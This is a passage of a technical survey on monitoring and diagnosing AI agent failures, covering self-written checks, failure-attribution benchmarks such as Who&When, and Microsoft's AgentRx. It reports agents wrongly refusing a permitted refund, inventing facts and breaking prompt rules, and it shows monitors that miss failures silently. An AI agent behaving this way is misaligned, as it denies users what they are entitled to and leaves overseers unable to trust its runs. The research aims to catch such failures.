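Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt with a broad set of evaluations on each model, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it promised a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

This last measure alone might not have exposed the caching bug, which stayed hidden in most command-line sessions of the public version too. Better code review might have caught it. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant repositories, but not with Opus 4.6. The company is adding support for more repositories to the reviewer. Its list of measures doesn't include routinely comparing live traces between versions, though a gradual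 rollout would make that easier.

### Checks that stay silent

The tests that Claude Code passed covered the conditions its developers had thought of. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) examined a similar weakness in checks that agents write for their own programs. The agents wrote programs to carry out a task without calling a model at each step, and improved them over repeated trials. In some versions of the experiment, the agents also had instructions to write checks on whatever their programs relied on. They kept a new version of a program only if it performed the task better, so nothing rewarded good checks.

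The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment in ways that still left the task possible. They counted a failure when the program kept less than half of its original performance. A check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes. The main results are for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| Setting | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by a simple outcome rule |
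|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily report from app data) | 28 | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. After the researchers made divers swim away from the submarine, it never reached one, so the check never ran and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero. The outcome rule, which raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number, caught most such failures. It could not work in AppWorld, where the program cannot check whether its report is correct, and the refund agent has the same problem.

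The evidence that Craftax is an exception is thin. Its eight failures came from three programs, whose checks also raised alarms in 32% of the cases where a program still worked after a change. The other percentages are also uncertain. When the researchers pooled all programs with checks and accounted for the small number of programs and changes, only AppWorld's miss rate was clearly above 50%.

Codex could usually repair failures when asked. The researchers called it back without saying what had changed, and it fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all 92 in AppWorld and the server task. They then used the recorded repairs to simulate ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. In Seaquest, an unrepaired program achieved 35% of its normal ten-day result. When the program's own checks triggered repairs, it reached 46%, and perfect repairs would have added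 only one percentage point. A separate monitor, built from records of normal runs, raised the result to 81%. Better detection helped two weaker models much less, because their repairs often failed.

Codex also wrote far better checks when the instructions explained that it would be called back only if a check broke. Its miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in a new set of Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open-weight models given the same explanation still missed at least 84% in AppWorld.

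### Run length as a warning sign

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and suggests that monitoring or early stopping could reduce computing costs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested the link between run length and failure on 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 programming tasks.

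For each agent, failed runs were again longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Task | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, solved | 25 steps, solved |
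| Medium | 45 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

Each agent's failures are longer than its successes, because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. On the medium task, the only one where the outcomes differ, the successful run is longer. An alarm on long runs would mostly flag hard tasks, and stopping those runs early could cut off an agent that was about to succeed. Comparing runs on the same task also has a weakness, because the agents that solve a task others fail tend to be stronger and may simply work longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that teams shouldn't use length alone to detect failure.

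The way agents worked gave more consistent signals. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks, as did those that spent more of the run on testing. These are correlations across 19 agents, and one agent solved 78% of its tasks with almost no testing, so they are weak evidence about any single run. But each agent's habits stayed much the same on simple and complex tasks, so a sudden change after a release would be a reason to look at the traces, even if the average run length had not changed.

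Length is also a late signal. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,184 failed runs of agents working in a computer terminal. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

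## Finding the step that caused a failure in the Who&When benchmark

Zhao and colleagues needed people to read more than a thousand of those terminal runs and mark the decisive error in each. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this work instead. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive error. Researchers have since tried many attribution methods on it.

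### How Zhang and colleagues built it

Every run comes from a multi-agent system, in which several agents with different roles take turns working on one task. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. The CaptainAgent algorithm assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these teams produced the 126 "generated" runs. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, open files, write code and run it. Generated runs have at most ten steps, while hand-crafted ones have up to 130.

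Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named one agent and one step as the cause of the failure, explained why, and noted whether they were sure. They discussed the unsure cases until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's labels to see whether they had applied the same standards. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

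Zhang and colleagues score methods by step accuracy and by agent accuracy, the share of runs in which a method picks the agent labeled as responsible. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve but less useful. If the browsing agent took 20 of a run's 40 steps, an engineer who knows it was responsible still has 20 steps to check.

### Three prompts and their scores in 2025

The researchers tried three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

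- **Whole run at once:** the model reads the full log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. On the refund run it might stop at step 2, before it could see that the agent never used the wrong month.
- **Binary search:** the model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

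The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the prompt did not include the correct answer to the question.

| Prompt | Agent accuracy, generated | Agent accuracy, hand-crafted | Step accuracy, generated | Step accuracy, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole run at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
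| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Without the correct answer, all three prompts were less accurate than random guessing at finding the right step on generated runs. Including the answer raised the step-by-step prompt's accuracy on these runs to 25.5%. The paper's headline figure of 14.2% is that prompt's average accuracy across both groups of runs, with and without the answer.

Some of this weakness came from miscounting steps. *DoVer* (2025) repeated the whole-run test with the correct answer in the prompt. GPT-4o gave a step number past the end of the log in 14% of hand-crafted runs and 21% of generated ones. Numbering the steps in the prompt raised step accuracy from 6% to 21% on hand-crafted runs and from 15% to 40% on generated ones, while agent accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o had apparently often recognised the faulty passage but could not give its number, so the 2025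 scores make later progress look larger than it was.

### Tracing how an error spreads

Later methods look at how the steps depend on one another. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, present a search with four stages, each carried out by a language model:

1. The model writes down what a good run would require, based on the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the intermediate steps yet, because a failed run can contain plausible reasoning that would bias it. It then summarises the run at several levels of detail and lists suspicious steps.
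2. It labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. A step whose output nobody uses is a dead end.
3. It keeps up to three candidates and judges whether correcting each would have led to the right answer. If several would, it takes the earliest.
4. It compares the chosen step with the two steps on either side and argues for and against each.

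In the refund run, the wrong month would be a dead end. The refusal depends on the choice of order, so the search would move back from step 7 to step 4. FALAT doesn't rerun the agent, so the test in stage 3 is only the model's judgement.

Rafi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the layered summaries lowered step accuracy from 42.0% to 31.7% on generated runs and from 22.2% to 17.2% on hand-crafted ones. Removing the description of a good run lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on generated runs but did not lower it on hand-crafted ones.

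In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present DeFA, a method that uses two graphs to look for the decisive error in a failed run. The first graph connects each step to the later steps that use its instructions, results or conclusions. The second, the failure propagation graph, starts from suspicious steps and traces where their content came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. A model then picks the decisive error from the steps in the second graph. If a run is too long to analyse at once, DeFA analyses one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

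In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the one just below it. At step 19, an agent answered five, but the correct number was six. DeFA linked steps 12, 16 and 19. Because the table at step 12 was correct and step 19 only repeated the count, DeFA selected step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the human annotators had.

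### Using a model's internal signals

The steps that follow a mistake can look more like errors than the mistake itself. A wrong click may seem harmless, while the failed attempts to recover from it fill the log with error messages. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. Their method, SOAP, corrects for it using internal values from a language model that reads the run.

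As the model reads, it represents each step as a long list of numbers. SOAP first collects these representations from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the common patterns mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a step a high error score S if it fits a selected range of these patterns poorly. It then adds evidence from later steps:

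adjusted score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is the average error score of the later steps, each weighted by the model's attention to step i when processing that step. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much B(i) counts.

Suppose the refusal at step 7 has an error score of 0.9 and the choice of order at step 4 has a score of 0.6. The steps that draw on step 4 average 0.8, while step 8, the only step after the refusal, scores 0.1. With γ at 0.5, step 4's score rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 and step 7's to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, so SOAP selects step 4.

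SOAP needs access to the internals of the model that reads the run, but not of the agent that produced it, so a small open model can examine the runs of a closed one. SOAP calculates its scores without step labels, but the researchers used labels from 20% of the runs to choose γ and other settings. A company would need some labelled runs of its own to tune SOAP the same way.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, investigated why models miss the faulty step. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise it. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the best prompt found the step in 14.3% of generated runs and 7.1% of hand-crafted ones, while the probes found it in 47.6% and 28.6%. They conclude that the information is often present in the model but missing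 from its answers.

Some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier text, tend to focus on the faulty step, while others strongly influence the answer. A method called "grafting" takes the step favoured by the heads that locate errors and adds a signal for it to the heads that influence the answer. This raised the same Qwen model's score to 30.2% on generated runs and 10.7% on hand-crafted ones.

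The comparison between probes and prompts is slightly uneven because the probes learned from labelled runs, while the prompts contained no labelled examples. Some of the gap may come from the probes learning where annotators tend to place their labels. The grafting result is better evidence that the information is present, although the researchers also used labelled runs to find the heads that locate errors.

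### The best scores in 2026

These papers test different models, and some report scores for only part of the benchmark, so the table compares each result with the strongest competing method tested in the same paper on the same model. CHIEF builds a causal graph from the log, and ErrorProbe works backwards from visible symptoms.

| Method and model | Tested by | Runs scored | Step accuracy | Strongest rival |
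|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | Rafi and colleagues | All generated | 46.0% | CHIEF, 37.3% |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | Rafi and colleagues | All hand-crafted | 29.1% | CHIEF, 10.3% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Deng and colleagues | All 184 together | 52.7% | ErrorProbe, 43.5% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Half of generated | 47.6% | ErrorProbe, 39.7% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Half of hand-crafted | 34.5% | ErrorProbe, 21.8% |

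DeFA has the best result on the full benchmark and the highest agent accuracy in its comparison, at 72.3%. FALAT's two best scores come from different models. With MiniMax 2.5 alone, it scored 46.0% and 25.9%, or about 40% over all 184 runs.

Newer models do well even with plain prompts. Zheng and colleagues measured 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on generated runs and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on hand-crafted ones. Both figures are higher than any in the table for the same group of runs, but the samples differ. Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit a test set of 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted runs. On the hand-crafted runs, Opus 4.8 beat the newer Opus 5 by 3.6 points, a difference of one run. Deng and colleagues didn't test DeFA on these models, so it is unclear how much the method would improve their results.

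DeFA's advantage also shrinks when the answer can be less exact. With the whole-run prompt, GLM-5.2 finds the exact step in 17.9% of runs, comes within one step in 46.7%, and comes within three in 68.5%. With DeFA, the figures are 52.7%, 57.1% and 71.7%, so the lead falls from 35 points to three. A margin of three steps is wide when most runs have no more than ten, but an engineer who reads the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA.

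### Three meanings of "the faulty step"

People use "the faulty step" for at least three different things:

| Meaning | Refund run | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| First defective decision | Step 2, wrong purchase month | Finding careless habits, even harmless ones |
| Earliest step whose correction would have sufficed | Step 4, wrong order | Choosing a repair |
| First unrecoverable error | Step 8, ticket closed for good | Placing an approval or another safeguard |

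Until step 8, the agent could still have checked the orders again and reversed its refusal. Huo and colleagues describe diagnosis as partly a question of when failure became inevitable, and a method that named step 8 would answer that question correctly. It would still count as wrong on Who&When, where the correct answer is the step with the decisive error.

The definition of the decisive error in Who&When can be read in two ways. Zhang and colleagues imagine replacing one action with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones "to ensure correctness". If this means that the agent makes no further mistakes, the decisive error is simply the first mistake. Correcting step 2 would then also make the refund run succeed, because the agent would go on to choose the right order. If the agent instead carries on as it normally would, the run still fails after step 2 is corrected,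 and step 4 is decisive.

*DoVer* reproduces the annotators' written instructions, which differ again. Annotators were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. The refund run has only one agent, so an annotator who followed the instructions literally would label step 2.

*DoVer* also reviewed 29 hand-crafted runs based on GAIA questions and found no obvious error at the labelled step in seven of them. One run contains four attempts to identify the oldest flavour and then inspect a photo. The labelled step is step 24, in the first attempt, but the system partly recovered from whatever went wrong there. The third attempt found the right flavour, and the task was nearly solved when the run reached its limit on rounds at step 129.

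In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate the origin of the failure in 88 Who&When runs, defining it as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Claude's annotation matched the human label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step only acted on it. When it came later, the agents had in most cases repaired the labelled mistake, and a different one caused the failure. The annotations show that the step identified depends heavily on how the origin is defined, but they can't show which label is right in each case, because the researchers report checking only those 11 later cases by hand.

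### Agreement between annotators

Annotators often disagree on the exact step, even when they share a definition. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces the TraceElephant benchmark, three annotators first worked independently with complete execution traces. Their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

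A pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used a simpler task, finding the first false claim in a model's written reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed in 86% of cases on whether there was an error, but in only 43% on the exact step and 64% within one step. A method as good as one of these annotators would therefore score only about 43% against the labels of another. Annotators can make the final labels more reliable by discussing them, but more than one step may still be to blame. Some of the answers counted as wrong in DeFA's 52.7% score may therefore still be useful to an engineer.

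*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes keeping several expert opinions instead of forcing a single answer, and its benchmark, MP-Bench, scores a method against all of them. The paper attributes much of language models' poor performance in earlier studies to restrictive benchmarks. The *DoVer* results only partly support this. Adding the annotators' instructions to the numbered prompt slightly improved GPT-4o's performance on hand-crafted runs but worsened it on generated ones.

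A benchmark that allows several answers needs careful scoring. In Aegis, another benchmark, the task is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

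### Long runs with several errors

The generated runs are about as long as many of the deployed runs Pan and colleagues surveyed, but coding agents' runs are often far longer. Zhang and colleagues found that step accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three of their prompts on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

Longer runs also contain more errors that could be the decisive one. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks. They found 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, 7% were harmless, and the remaining 31% persisted to the end of the run.

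The TrajDebug method follows each error through the run. It accepts an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong statement and the text that contradicts it. It then checks whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error affected the end of the run. An error counts as affecting the end if it led to an irreversible change, left a lasting violation of the task, or took more than half of the run to repair. A language model chooses the decisive error from those that remain. In the refund run, TrajDebug should drop the wrong month as harmless and keep the wrong order, which led to a closed ticket.

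Qi and colleagues also built TrajErrBench, a benchmark of 486 failed runs: 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, averaging 29 steps, and 86 programming runs from SWE-Bench Pro, averaging 120. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the τ²-Bench runs (0.91) but less on the programming runs (0.67). TrajDebug found the labelled step in 52.8% of the τ²-Bench runs, practically the same as a plain prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro (52.5%). On the longer programming runs, it found the step in only 21 of 86 (24.4%), while the best plain prompts found it in 15.

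More than one error can contribute to a failure. In 34 of 95 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. Correcting only the labelled step might not fix such a run. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that FALAT assumes a failure has a small set of decisive steps, and that it may be less precise when several errors interact.

Some failures don't come from an agent's decision. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang, Wen and colleagues found these cases with a text search rather than relying on Claude's judgement. In 21 of the 25, the label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause, usually the web-browsing agent. An earlier mistake by that agent may have kept the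 run from finishing sooner, but improving only its browsing would leave the faulty error handling in place.

### Failures that researchers create on purpose

Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, avoids disputes over labels by starting with successful runs. Its creators inject an error at one step and keep the run only if it then fails. The label is reliable in the sense that the run succeeded before they changed that step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

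Scores are much higher on these runs. With GLM-5.2, DeFA finds the step in 80.3% of a sample of 300, compared with 52.7% on Who&When. The whole-run prompt's score rises even more, from 17.9% to 69.7%. Some of the difference may come from clearer labels, but injected errors can also be easier to spot.

Xu and Gao tested this with a simple classifier that looks at the words of each step in isolation, so it can't compare the step with the rest of the run, as a real diagnosis often requires. For ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, the classifier picked the injected step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 picked it in only 59%. For another system, smolagents, the classifier picked the right step in 95% of 3,276 runs. It may succeed because the mistakes are explicit in the text of the altered steps or because the injection leaves traces there, and the tests don't show which.

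In nearly every ALFAgent run, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the injected error, which is a more obvious clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both found at least 99.7% of the errors. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most nine. A judge trained on injected errors could therefore fail on a company's real traffic.

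AFTraj mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own, and the two kinds rank methods differently. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors overall, but the classifier did better on injected errors (65.7% vs. 48.1%) and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% vs. 20.0%). All the coding failures in AFTraj are injected, so the type of task may account for part of the difference.

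### Production runs without a failure label

Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro, both test methods on runs that have already failed. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro therefore doesn't test whether a system can predict failures while keeping false alarms within a limit. With ten failures among 10,000 requests a day, as in the sampling example, a method that always names a faulty step would also name one in each of the 9,990 good runs, so the shop would have to identify the ten failed runs before using it.

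The Who&When tasks are also safer than much production work. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues read, no agent changed an outside system. The benchmark can show whether a method finds the wrong choice of order, but it is of little use for errors like closing the ticket, which correcting the agent's answer can't undo.

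## How Microsoft's AgentRx checks each step against rules

AgentRx, an open-source tool from Microsoft, checks each step of a failed run against explicit rules, then gives the violations to an LLM judge as evidence. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compare these rules to software contracts, which state how other code may use a component and so expose misuse. The Who&When study instead prompts a model to find the mistake by reading the log.

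### From raw log to diagnosis

Agent systems write their logs in different formats, so AgentRx first converts each run into a common list of steps. Each step holds one or more events, with fields such as the agent's name, the tool and the content. A new system needs only an adapter for its log format. If the format is unknown, the code in Microsoft's AgentRx repository uses a language model to convert the log.

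A language model then writes the rules, which Barke and colleagues call constraints. Global constraints come from the tool schemas, which define each tool's inputs and outputs, and from the company's policy document if there is one. Dynamic constraints come from the task and the steps so far. In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. The check for a dynamic constraint counted the options in the tool's response and got a different number.

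Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to a step, and an assertion, which must hold if it does. For constraint C at step k, the check returns:

- skip, if the guard is false
- satisfied or violated, with the evidence, if the guard is true

The guard keeps a rule about cancellations from flagging a greeting. Some assertions run as Python code, while others need a language model, for example to decide whether a customer agreed to a cancellation. Under a sample prompt for such checks, the model must mark each criterion as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear, and discard the unclear ones. This limits false alarms, but it can also miss violations if the trace is incomplete.

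AgentRx logs each violation with its step number and evidence. The judge reads this log together with the task, the full run and, in some configurations, a checklist of yes/no questions about each type of failure. It looks for the first failure that the agent did not later resolve, and it may overrule a logged violation that the context explains. It returns one critical step, one failure category and its reasons.

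### Two constraints for the refund run

Suppose the shop's policy requires the agent to give customers a chance to reply before it closes a ticket. AgentRx could then generate these two constraints, which are invented for illustration:

| | Order choice has support | Customer has replied |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Dynamic, after the lookup returned two orders | Global, from the policy and the `close_ticket` schema |
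| Guard | The agent requests a tool call with an order number | The agent calls `close_ticket` |
| Assertion | The customer named this order, or a tool result shows that it contains the headphones | A customer message comes after the agent's decision and before this call |
| Type of check | Language model | Python code |
| Step flagged | 4 | 8 |

At step 4 of the refund run, the agent requests the policy for order 1041, although the customer named no order and the lookup gave no product names. At step 8 it closes the ticket right after refusing. The judge should choose step 4, because the wrong order explains the refusal. Barke and colleagues say they target the first unrecoverable failure, but their annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not in fact recover, which in this run is step 4.

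### Gains over a judge without rules

The original benchmark contained 115 failed runs from three settings, and the abstract of *AgentRx* for the machine-learning conference ICML still describes this version. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that, on these runs, AgentRx beat prompting baselines by 23.6 percentage points at finding the failure step and 22.9 points at naming the cause.

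The current paper has 170 runs in four sets. The τ-bench runs are retail tasks with structured tools and a written policy. The Flash runs come from a system of agents that diagnoses recurring incidents in production cloud services. The Magentic-One runs are web and file tasks from Who&When. The mixed set covers nine more task areas from Who&When and MAST, a collection of multi-agent runs. Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs from the first three sets and agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.89.

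The table gives step accuracy with GPT-5 as the judge and constraints generated step by step:

| Setting | Runs | Judge alone | With checklist | With violations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 30.8% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| Mixed set | 45 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

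Adding the violations clearly helps on τ-bench and the mixed set, though the 12.8-point gain on τ-bench amounts to only five runs. On Flash and Magentic-One, the differences are at most three points. With both additions, category accuracy similarly rises from 30.8% to 47.0% on τ-bench and from 46.7% to 59.3% on the mixed set, but only from 58.7% to 59.5% on Flash.

The paper's headline gain of 75% is measured against a prompt adapted from Who&When, and much of it comes from a better judge. On τ-bench, the adapted prompt finds 18.8% of the steps, while AgentRx's judge finds 29.9% without being given any violations. On Flash, the judge alone accounts for nearly all of the rise from 64.3% to 82.5%.

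Flash's high scores are also partly due to its short runs, which have a median of three steps. A random guess on a three-step run is right a third of the time, and always guessing the same step could do better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares published attribution scores with rules that ignore a run's content, such as always naming the first step. Only six of ten results were reliably better than the best such rule.

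Barke and colleagues also tested generating all constraints at once from the full run. Their step accuracies don't clearly support their conclusion that generating constraints step by step is consistently better. With the checklist and violations, step-by-step generation scores 61.5% on the mixed set, compared with 50.4% for one-shot generation. On τ-bench, one-shot generation scores higher, with 42.7% compared with 39.3% for step-by-step generation.

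The benefit also depends on which model is the judge. With OpenAI's o3, adding both the checklist and violations raised step accuracy from 61.9% to 69.8% on Flash but slightly lowered it on Magentic-One. With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding violations improved category accuracy by 5.6 to 8.7 points on Flash and τ-bench, but accuracy changed little in the other two settings.

### What a category adds to a step number

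AgentRx sorts critical failures into nine categories. The counts below follow from the published percentages, which leave one of the 170 runs unaccounted for.

| Category | What happened at the critical step | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent misread a result or used only part of it | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skipped a required action or added an unplanned one | 41 |
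| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked information it needed | 21 |
| Invention of new information | The agent made up, altered or left out a fact | 17 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal or a condition | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked the agent | 10 |
| System failure | The agent could not reach a tool | 8 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user asked | 6 |
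| Invalid invocation | The agent sent a malformed tool call | 1 |

Malformed calls are the easiest failures to catch with a schema, but only one malformed call was a critical failure. Tools usually reject these calls with an error message, so the agent has a chance to correct them. Rules that compare the agent's conclusions with earlier tool results address a much larger share of the failures.

An engineer can use the step number to find where a run failed and the category to get an idea of what kind of problem to expect. The refund failure fits "under-specified user intent", because neither the customer nor the lookup had identified the order with the headphones. If the lookup had listed the products and the agent had misread them, step 4 would still be the critical step, but the category would be "misinterpretation of tool output". A clarifying question makes sense in the first case but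 not in the second, where the agent already had the answer. Categories also let a team count similar failures across runs, which step numbers don't, because step 4 of one run may be unrelated to step 4 of another.

MAST, the taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describes how systems of several agents break down. They developed it from 150 traces and then built a dataset of more than 1,600 from seven frameworks. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

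- **System design:** agents violate their task or role, or don't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** they restart conversations, drift from the task or ignore one another's input.
- **Task verification:** they check results badly or not at all.

*AgentDebug* instead sorts errors by whether they arise in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. Its debugging method achieved 17% higher step accuracy than the strongest baseline on annotated failures from a household simulation, general-assistant questions and web shopping. When an error is classed as a memory error, an engineer can look at the code that stores and retrieves information. These categories are less useful for an agent like the shop's, in which one model call may interpret a result, plan and act.

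| Taxonomy | Main question | Likely label for the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRx | Why did the critical step go wrong? | Under-specified user intent |
| MAST | Which patterns of failure appear in the run? | Fail to ask for clarification |
| AgentDebug | Which part of the agent made the error? | Planning |

A MAST pattern can appear in a run without causing its failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was more closely associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. AgentRx avoids some of this ambiguity by labelling only the critical step, but it gives less detail about coordination. For example, MAST has a mode for an agent that withholds information from another, while AgentRx has no separate category for this.

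MAST has no labels for malformed calls, unsupported requests, triggered guardrails or system failures. Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST runs, and it assigned 7.6% of them to categories that MAST lacks. The runs had no reference labels for AgentRx's task, so the test shows that AgentRx can process them but doesn't measure how accurate its diagnoses are.

No list of categories fits every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three MAST modes, including step repetition, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. A company could start its own list from a modest sample of failed runs. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a sample of 50 from 3,211 failed runs was enough to recover all the broad categories and 81% of the detailed ones, but finding nearly all the detailed ones took about 2,000 runs.

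### Missing and wrong rules

AgentRx can derive rules only from what a company has written down or what the run contains. τ-bench has a policy document, but Flash and Magentic-One have none, which may be one reason violations helped less there. Even a correct rule against refunds after 30 days would not have caught the error in the refund run, because the agent refused the refund. *Aegis* (2025), a study unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, distinguishes agents that do something forbidden from agents that wrongly believe a permitted action is forbidden. A list of prohibitions catches only the first kind, so the shop would also need a rule that requires a refund when the order qualifies.

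The model can also miss or distort rules when extracting them from a prompt. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, tested this with AgentPex, a related tool that checks agents against rules from their prompts and tool schemas. Nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt, and the other had lost a condition. Nine of ten passages from the prompts were captured in the rules, and the missing one concerned formatting. These samples are small, but a lost condition matters because it changes the policy, as it would if "refund within 30 days unless the item arrived broken" lost its "unless" clause.

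Irrelevant violations can mislead the judge too. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a faulty endpoint, but most of the logged violations concerned the choice of query and cluster. To address this, Barke and colleagues add an optional stage in which a language model removes constraints that look like false alarms before the judge sees the log. They acknowledge that weak or noisy signals can still misdirect the diagnosis and leave finding the smallest useful set of signals to future work.

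### Real violations that explain nothing

A real violation is not always the cause of the failure. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. That mistake caused the failure, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the system much later, at step 51.

Successful runs also break rules. Sharma and colleagues checked 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received full marks for their outcome and found at least one violation in 48 of them. The most common was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions prohibited. The first refund constraint would also flag some successful runs, which is a weakness. For example, it would flag an agent that guessed the newer order and correctly paid the refund.

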